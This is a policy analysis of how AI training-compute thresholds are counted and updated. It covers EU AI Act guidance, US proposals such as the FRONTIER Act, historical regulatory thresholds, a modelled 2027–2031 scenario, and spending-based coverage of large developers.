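The European Commission expects this to happen only in exceptional cases, according to its *General FAQ*. Digital Magazin's *Neu* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR puts the largest Llama 3 model at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Another company would have to add nearly 1.3 × 10^25 to become the provider. If it could not find or estimate the original figure, it would instead have to add a third of the legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24.

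The Commission chose a ratio because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. The ratio treats companies evenly but is a weak test of danger. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and those improvements often take far less than a third of the original training compute. Several companies could also modify a model in turn, each using less than a third of the original compute, without any of them becoming the provider.

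### One model, four totals

Suppose a single developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 3 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data.

| What the developer counts | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 7 × 10^25 | No |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| Pre-training and synthetic data | 1.0 × 10^26 | No, exactly on the line |
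| All three | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

The third total falls outside the American laws because they apply only above 10^26 operations. A developer that reads their clauses narrowly would stop counting at the second row and have no duties for this model. Under the Commission's counting rules, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26, or 9 × 10^25 if the developer published its synthetic data.

Smaller counting choices can also decide whether a model reaches the threshold. Suppose the developer kept only a tenth of the synthetic data it generated, and an agency let it exclude the operations used to generate the rest. The data would then add 3 × 10^24 operations instead of 3 × 10^25, and the total would fall to 9.3 × 10^25. If the developer had instead used all the data to train three models, the agency would have to decide whether to count all 3 × 10^25 operations toward each model or only a third. Counting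 a third would again put this model exactly at the threshold.

The narrow reading also gives developers a reason to replace some pre-training with better synthetic data, which could make a model more capable while lowering its official compute total.

### How EU guidance has already changed coverage

The Commission has moved a related threshold without a vote by Parliament or the Council. The AI Act gives no compute figure for the larger class of general-purpose models, which have only the lighter duties. The Commission's consultation draft of April 2025 suggested 10^22. The final guidelines in July raised this tenfold to 10^23 and added a test based on what the model can produce, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains.

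The Commission made the change because several of the models behind its first figure were non-commercial research projects. A threshold of 10^22 would also have covered more than the roughly 300 models that Epoch had counted above 10^23. The higher figure seems sensible, but the choice of examples in an annex helped determine which companies had duties.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a company that ignores them takes a risk. There is no clear sign that the Commission has revised the counting rules since. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines but describes the same 10^23 criterion as the July 2025 text. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has also published answers to common questions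 about compute thresholds and modified models, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

### What Congress would gain from delegating the count

Developers change their methods faster than Congress can amend a definition. A clause written in early 2024 could reasonably have left out reinforcement learning, but within two years that would have been a serious omission. An agency could have added reinforcement learning to the count while Congress kept control of the number. The agency could also publish worked examples so that two companies with the same model would calculate the same total. These examples would be useful even if the agency never changed the rules again.

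The disadvantage is that changing the counting rules can have much the same effect as changing the threshold. If an agency began to count the operations used to generate synthetic data, the model above would go from 9 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 operations. For models with the same share of synthetic-data operations, that is equivalent to lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 7.5 × 10^25. Under a law like the FRONTIER Act, an official who could not change the threshold could still cover more models this way, or cover fewer by giving low-precision operations less weight.

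Letting an agency set the counting rules also does little to address more efficient algorithms. If a later model needs only a hundredth of the operations to reach the same ability, and so falls below 10^26, no accurate count would put it above the threshold. Congress would still need some way to change the threshold or designate models below it.

After *Loper Bright*, the statute would have to make the agency's authority over counting explicit. Congress could attach these limits to that authority:

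- Congress decides the largest items itself. The statute should specify whether reinforcement learning, private synthetic data and a distillation teacher's training count, because each can move a model across the line.
- Every operation counts once and with equal weight. This prevents an agency from discounting low-precision arithmetic or counting a shared base model twice.
- Only operations that helped to produce the model count. The agency could not add a company's unrelated experiments or the computing that customers use when they ask questions.
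- The agency tests each new rule on models that developers have already reported. It publishes how many would enter or leave the law, and if the number of covered developers would change by more than a tenth, Congress has to approve the rule.
- A new rule applies only to training runs that begin after it takes effect, so a developer can plan a run under known rules.
- The statute includes a rule for modified models. If one company builds on another's model and the combined total exceeds 10^26, the company that made the last large modification reports on it.
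- The developer's best estimate decides whether it is covered. A developer that documents its method and is wrong by less than 30% pays no penalty, but it must start reporting once it finds the error.

The test on reported models would miss developers just below the threshold, because they don't have to report. Congress could require any developer with an estimate above 7.7 × 10^25 operations to send the agency its calculation. The developer in the example would then have to disclose its estimate of 9 × 10^25 operations and explain why it left out the synthetic data.

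## The designs compared on one scenario

The table compares the older thresholds with the current AI ones by who could change each number and whether anyone did.

| Case and starting number | Who could move it | Direction | Time for a change | Times used | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer notices, 2,000 MTOPS | President, after a report to Congress | Up | 60 to 180 days' wait | Five, 1999 to 2002 | Too broad, then poorly justified increases |
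| Merger notices, $50 million | Formula | Either | 30 days | Yearly since 2005 | Too broad until 2001, unclear since |
| Cash reports, $10,000 | Treasury | Either | No national change | None since 1972 | Too broad |
| Form 13F, $100 million | SEC | Down, with power to raise in doubt | No change | None since 1975 | Too broad |
| Bank supervision, $50 billion | Congress, or the Federal Reserve for some rules | Fed could only raise | Eight years | Once, by Congress | Too broad, then arguably too narrow |
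| Non-bank designation, no number | Council of regulators | Adds firms | Up to 120 days from notice | Four firms | Disputed |
| Executive Order 14110, 10^26 | Commerce | Either | Unfinished after 15 months | None | Too early to tell |
| EU AI Act, 10^25 | Commission | Either | Three to six months after adoption | None since 2024 | Probably too broad |
| California SB 53, 10^26 | Legislature, after advice | Either | About 19 months, if legislators cooperate | None yet | Too early to tell |

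Only two of these thresholds changed regularly. The merger threshold changes because a formula adjusts it without anyone having to decide, and the supercomputer threshold changed because computer makers kept asking for increases. Where officials had to act on their own initiative, the threshold usually stayed the same. Whether they had the power to raise it or lower it made little difference, since the Treasury, the SEC and the Federal Reserve all kept their national thresholds unchanged.

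These cases give little evidence about whether an agency would lower a threshold when it should. Prices, stock markets and chip speeds all rose, so most of the thresholds came to cover too much, and the companies affected had a reason to ask for higher ones. A compute threshold can also miss dangerous models, and their developers have no reason to ask an agency to lower it.

### How quickly agencies and legislatures act

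A federal rule usually takes between one and two years to go from proposal to final version. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, updated in 2018, cites one study that found an average of 511 days and another that found an average of about 18 months. In the second study, half of all rules took 13 months or less, but a quarter took at least 41 months. The median was 8 months at the SEC and 24 months at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

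GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) gives a much longer average of about four years for 16 rules, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. GAO warns that its sample is not representative, and it counted from the start of an agency's work instead of from the published proposal. The shorter figures seem more relevant to a rule that changes one number, if the agency already has its evidence. Industry opposition could still slow the rule down. The workplace safety regulator, OSHA, expects such opposition and finished only four rules, averaging ten years each, in the period that the Cato Institute studied.

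Statutory deadlines have limited effect. In the rulemakings from 1988 to 2003 that the Congressional Research Service cites, agencies met only 27% of their deadlines, and having a deadline shortened the process by about 100 days on average. The R Street Institute's *Study* found a slightly better record, with agencies missing more than 1,400 deadlines between 1995 and 2014, about half of the total.

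A company or group harmed by an agency's delay can sue, but a court can order only an action that the law requires. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary "may" increase a threshold and "shall" review it every two years. A court could therefore order an overdue review, but probably not an increase. It also couldn't tell the agency what number to choose.

Congress has a stronger tool called a hammer provision, which attaches a consequence to a missed deadline. Under the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, proposed food-labelling rules would become binding if the FDA did not finish the final ones within 24 months. The FDA, which habitually missed deadlines, substantially met this one. But a case study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that the agency neglected other duties and arguably had too little time to settle some of the science.

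Congress can be much slower than an agency. It went 24 years without changing the merger threshold and eight without changing the bank threshold, and it has not changed the Form 13F figure in 51 years. The supercomputer statute still gives its level in MTOPS, 20 years after Commerce stopped using that measure. Four statutes are too few to estimate an average delay, and a threshold that Congress updated promptly would attract less attention. Congress can also move faster when an industry wants something, as it did when it shortened the wait for higher supercomputer levels.

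### Assumptions for 2027 to 2031

Suppose a federal reporting law takes effect in January 2027 with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The law is aimed at models that could help a non-expert make a biological weapon. By January 2031, 200 models exceed the threshold, and a developer has trained a model with this ability using only 5 × 10^24 operations.

The rest of the scenario depends on these assumptions:

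- The number of models above 10^26 is 30 in January 2027, then 60, 100, 150 and 200. This is slower than the median projection from Epoch AI, which passes 200 by 2030.
- A threshold of 10^25 covers one and a half times as many models as 10^26, and a threshold of 10^27 covers half as many. The first ratio comes from figures that Sexton cites for 2030, which are 357 models above 10^25 and 239 above 10^26.
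- The compute needed for the dangerous ability falls by a factor of 3 each year. Every January, one developer releases a model that has the ability and uses the least compute possible at that date.
- The largest training run takes 4 × 10^27 operations in January 2027 and grows fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects the largest models of 2030 to use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, which implies the same growth.
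- The index multiplies the threshold by four each January to match that growth, and this keeps the number of covered models at about 30.
- An agency that can change the number reviews it in January 2029 and publishes a proposal that month. The final rule takes 18 months, and the new number takes effect 180 days later.
- An agency that can only give advice reports every January from 2028, and legislators adopt its first recommendation for a change within a year.
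- The two-way range runs from 10^25 to 10^27.
- An agency that can designate models finds each January's model at once and covers it within two months.

The second assumption gives 150 models above 10^25 in January 2029, which is within the range of 103 to 306 that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts for the end of 2028. The last assumption is generous, since models that companies use only internally are hard to find.

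### What happens each year

In the table, each cell gives the threshold in force in January and whether the law covers that month's dangerous model.

| Design | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Models covered in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the ability needs | 4.1 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | |
| Fixed number | 10^26, yes | 10^26, yes | 10^26, no | 10^26, no | 10^26, no | 200 |
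| Advisory update, adopted | 10^26, yes | 10^26, yes | 10^26, no | 10^25, yes | 10^25, no | 300 |
| Index to largest run | 10^26, yes | 4 × 10^26, no | 1.6 × 10^27, no | 6.4 × 10^27, no | 2.6 × 10^28, no | about 30 |
| Increase-only power | 10^26, yes | 10^26, yes | 10^26, no | 10^26, no | 10^27, no | 100 |
| Two-way range | 10^26, yes | 10^26, yes | 10^26, no | 10^26, no | 10^25, no | 300 |
| Fixed number with designation | 10^26, yes | 10^26, yes | 10^26, by designation | 10^26, by designation | 10^26, by designation | 203 |

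With the threshold fixed in statute, the law misses the dangerous models from 2029 onwards while covering more and more others. The dangerous model in 2031 uses only one-twentieth of the threshold compute.

The advisory design does the same if legislators ignore the advice. In the version shown, the agency recommends no change in January 2028, because the ability still needs more than 10^26 operations. A year later it recommends 10^25, and Congress passes an act that takes effect in January 2030. The new threshold covers that month's model, but by the middle of May 2030 the ability needs fewer than 10^25 operations. This result depends on Congress following the advice. If Congress had a one-in-five chance of acting in each of 2029 and 2030, the chance of any change by January 2031 would be 36%.

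Indexing the threshold gives officials the steadiest workload, but it starts missing the dangerous models a year earlier than the fixed threshold does. By 2031 it exempts a model trained with 10^28 operations, 2,000 times the compute needed for the dangerous ability.

With the increase-only power, the official who reviews the threshold in January 2029 knows that the number of reports has more than tripled and that a model below the threshold has the dangerous ability. The official can raise the threshold to reduce the number of reports but cannot lower it to cover that model. The table is based on an increase to 10^27, which takes effect at the end of December 2030 and exempts about 100 models. If the official decides against an increase, the result is the same as under the fixed threshold.

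The two-way range is better in theory, but in this scenario the change comes too late. The agency proposes 10^25 in January 2029, and the new threshold takes effect almost two years later. Any new obligations then apply to the 2029 and 2030 models but not to the 2031 model, which uses half the threshold compute. Covering the 100 extra models would cost developers and officials about $8 million a year on the earlier estimates.

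A faster rule would help for one year. If Congress made the proposed threshold binding after six months without a final rule, 10^25 would take effect in late December 2029, in time for the January 2030 model. If the rulemaking took 41 months, the threshold would not change until the end of 2032.

Designation is the only one of these designs that covers the 2031 model, and it adds only three models to the 200. But it doesn't remove any of the 200, and if officials never learned of the 2031 model, designation would fail to cover it, just as the fixed number does.

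The results also depend on how fast methods improve. If the compute needed for the ability fell tenfold a year to reach 5 × 10^24 operations in 2031, it would have been 5 × 10^26 in January 2029. The agency would see no reason to lower the threshold at that review, and by the next one the compute needed would already be 20 times below the threshold. If the compute needed only halved each year, it would have been 8 × 10^25 operations in 2027, so the law would have missed the dangerous models from its first month. In both cases, a range with a lower limit of 10^25 still would not cover the 2031 model.

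Congress could let the agency set the threshold as low as 10^24, which would allow it to cover that model. But the agency would have to guess in January 2029 how much compute the ability would require by 2031, and too low a guess could extend the reporting requirement to hundreds of ordinary models.

### The arguments for leaving the number to legislators

A compute threshold fixed in statute gives developers certainty when they plan training runs years ahead. This matters most when crossing the threshold triggers audits or limits on release.

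The threshold also involves a value judgement. Tests can show that a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations has a dangerous ability, but not how many harmless models the government should monitor to find it. Voters can remove legislators who get that balance wrong. Congress could make this judgement by stating which abilities the law targets and how large a burden is acceptable, then leave an agency to work out the number.

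The argument about a hostile or captured agency is harder to answer. If the agency could only raise the threshold, and had no maximum, a hostile or captured official could exempt every model in the scenario. The two-way range would leave about 100 models covered in 2031. The fixed number would keep all 200 covered, though the same official could still leave the reports unread or decline to penalise companies that didn't file them. An agency could also be captured without being hostile, since Commerce relied on manufacturers' forecasts to justify raising the supercomputer threshold in 2002.

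In the older cases, however, inaction was more common than misuse, which makes the danger of delegation look smaller.

### The arguments for an agency

Supporters of delegation think that a law without updates will fail by default. In *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, which advised the expert group that California's governor convened, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy".

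The argument that an agency would act faster is that a typical rule takes 18 months, while Congress has left some numbers unchanged for years or decades. An agency can also run tests and see confidential reports from several companies, and it can follow training methods more closely than members of Congress, who also have to vote on issues such as farm subsidies and defence.

Weil and colleagues suggest remedies for three common objections to letting an agency update a definition. Regular reviews on a known schedule would reduce surprises. A clause that states the law's purpose and limits the agency's options would prevent the agency from, for example, turning a law on extreme risks into one on ordinary chatbots. Because agencies may lack knowledge or staff, the law should also name a competent agency and give it money, data and access to experts.

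The first two remedies are fairly easy to write into a statute. The third depends on Congress providing enough money every year, and without it the agency may lack the expertise that is a reason to let it update the threshold. The officials who reviewed the supercomputer levels told GAO that they lacked the resources.

Maldonado would have CAISI, in consultation with companies, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities instead of compute. Such a definition would cover all five January models in the scenario. But a developer would need test results to know whether the law applied. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) warns that this would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. A compute threshold avoids that incentive because the reporting duty doesn't depend on test results.

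### Regulating large developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to avoid most of the updating problem by covering companies based on their spending. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimated in 2025 that five to ten American firms were developing frontier systems.

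They argue that frontier companies and their budgets change much more slowly than models do. A legislator can also follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods. Officials would not have to decide whether synthetic data or a failed training run counts toward a total. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and an attempt would be obvious with so few companies involved.

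A law that covers the company would also reach risks that no single model creates. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method from a foreign government, miss an employee who is sabotaging its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models together on one task. The law could require each company to report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found, so nobody would have to define when a modified model became a new one.

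The proposal would also cover small models from large companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding but probably took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If a company with a $1 billion research budget trained the 2031 model in the scenario, the proposal would cover that company without any designation, while the FRONTIER Act would cover it only if it had also trained a model above 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept a combined test as a sensible intermediate step.

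Weil and colleagues prefer compute thresholds for now, combined with other measures. They argue that reasoning models weaken the link between training compute and risk less than critics think, because a model with more training compute still tends to do better when models use the same amount of compute to answer. A spending threshold might also need more updating than Ball and Ramakrishnan expect, because AI budgets are growing and many more companies could spend $1 billion by 2031.

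The more serious reply is that small developers may also train dangerous models. At $3 per chip-hour, 5 × 10^24 operations cost about $10 million, or 1% of the proposed spending threshold. If a company with a $30 million budget trained the 2031 model, the law would not apply to that company. Updating the dollar figure wouldn't solve this, because a threshold low enough to include the company would also include many startups.

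Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection and answer that even if dangerous abilities had spread widely, the most advanced companies would still create distinctive risks and need their own rules. If only a few smaller firms had a particular ability, a separate rule might cover them. If it had spread further, they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, but they write that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate the remaining risks. A power to designate could cover the $30 million company, as long as officials discovered what it had trained.
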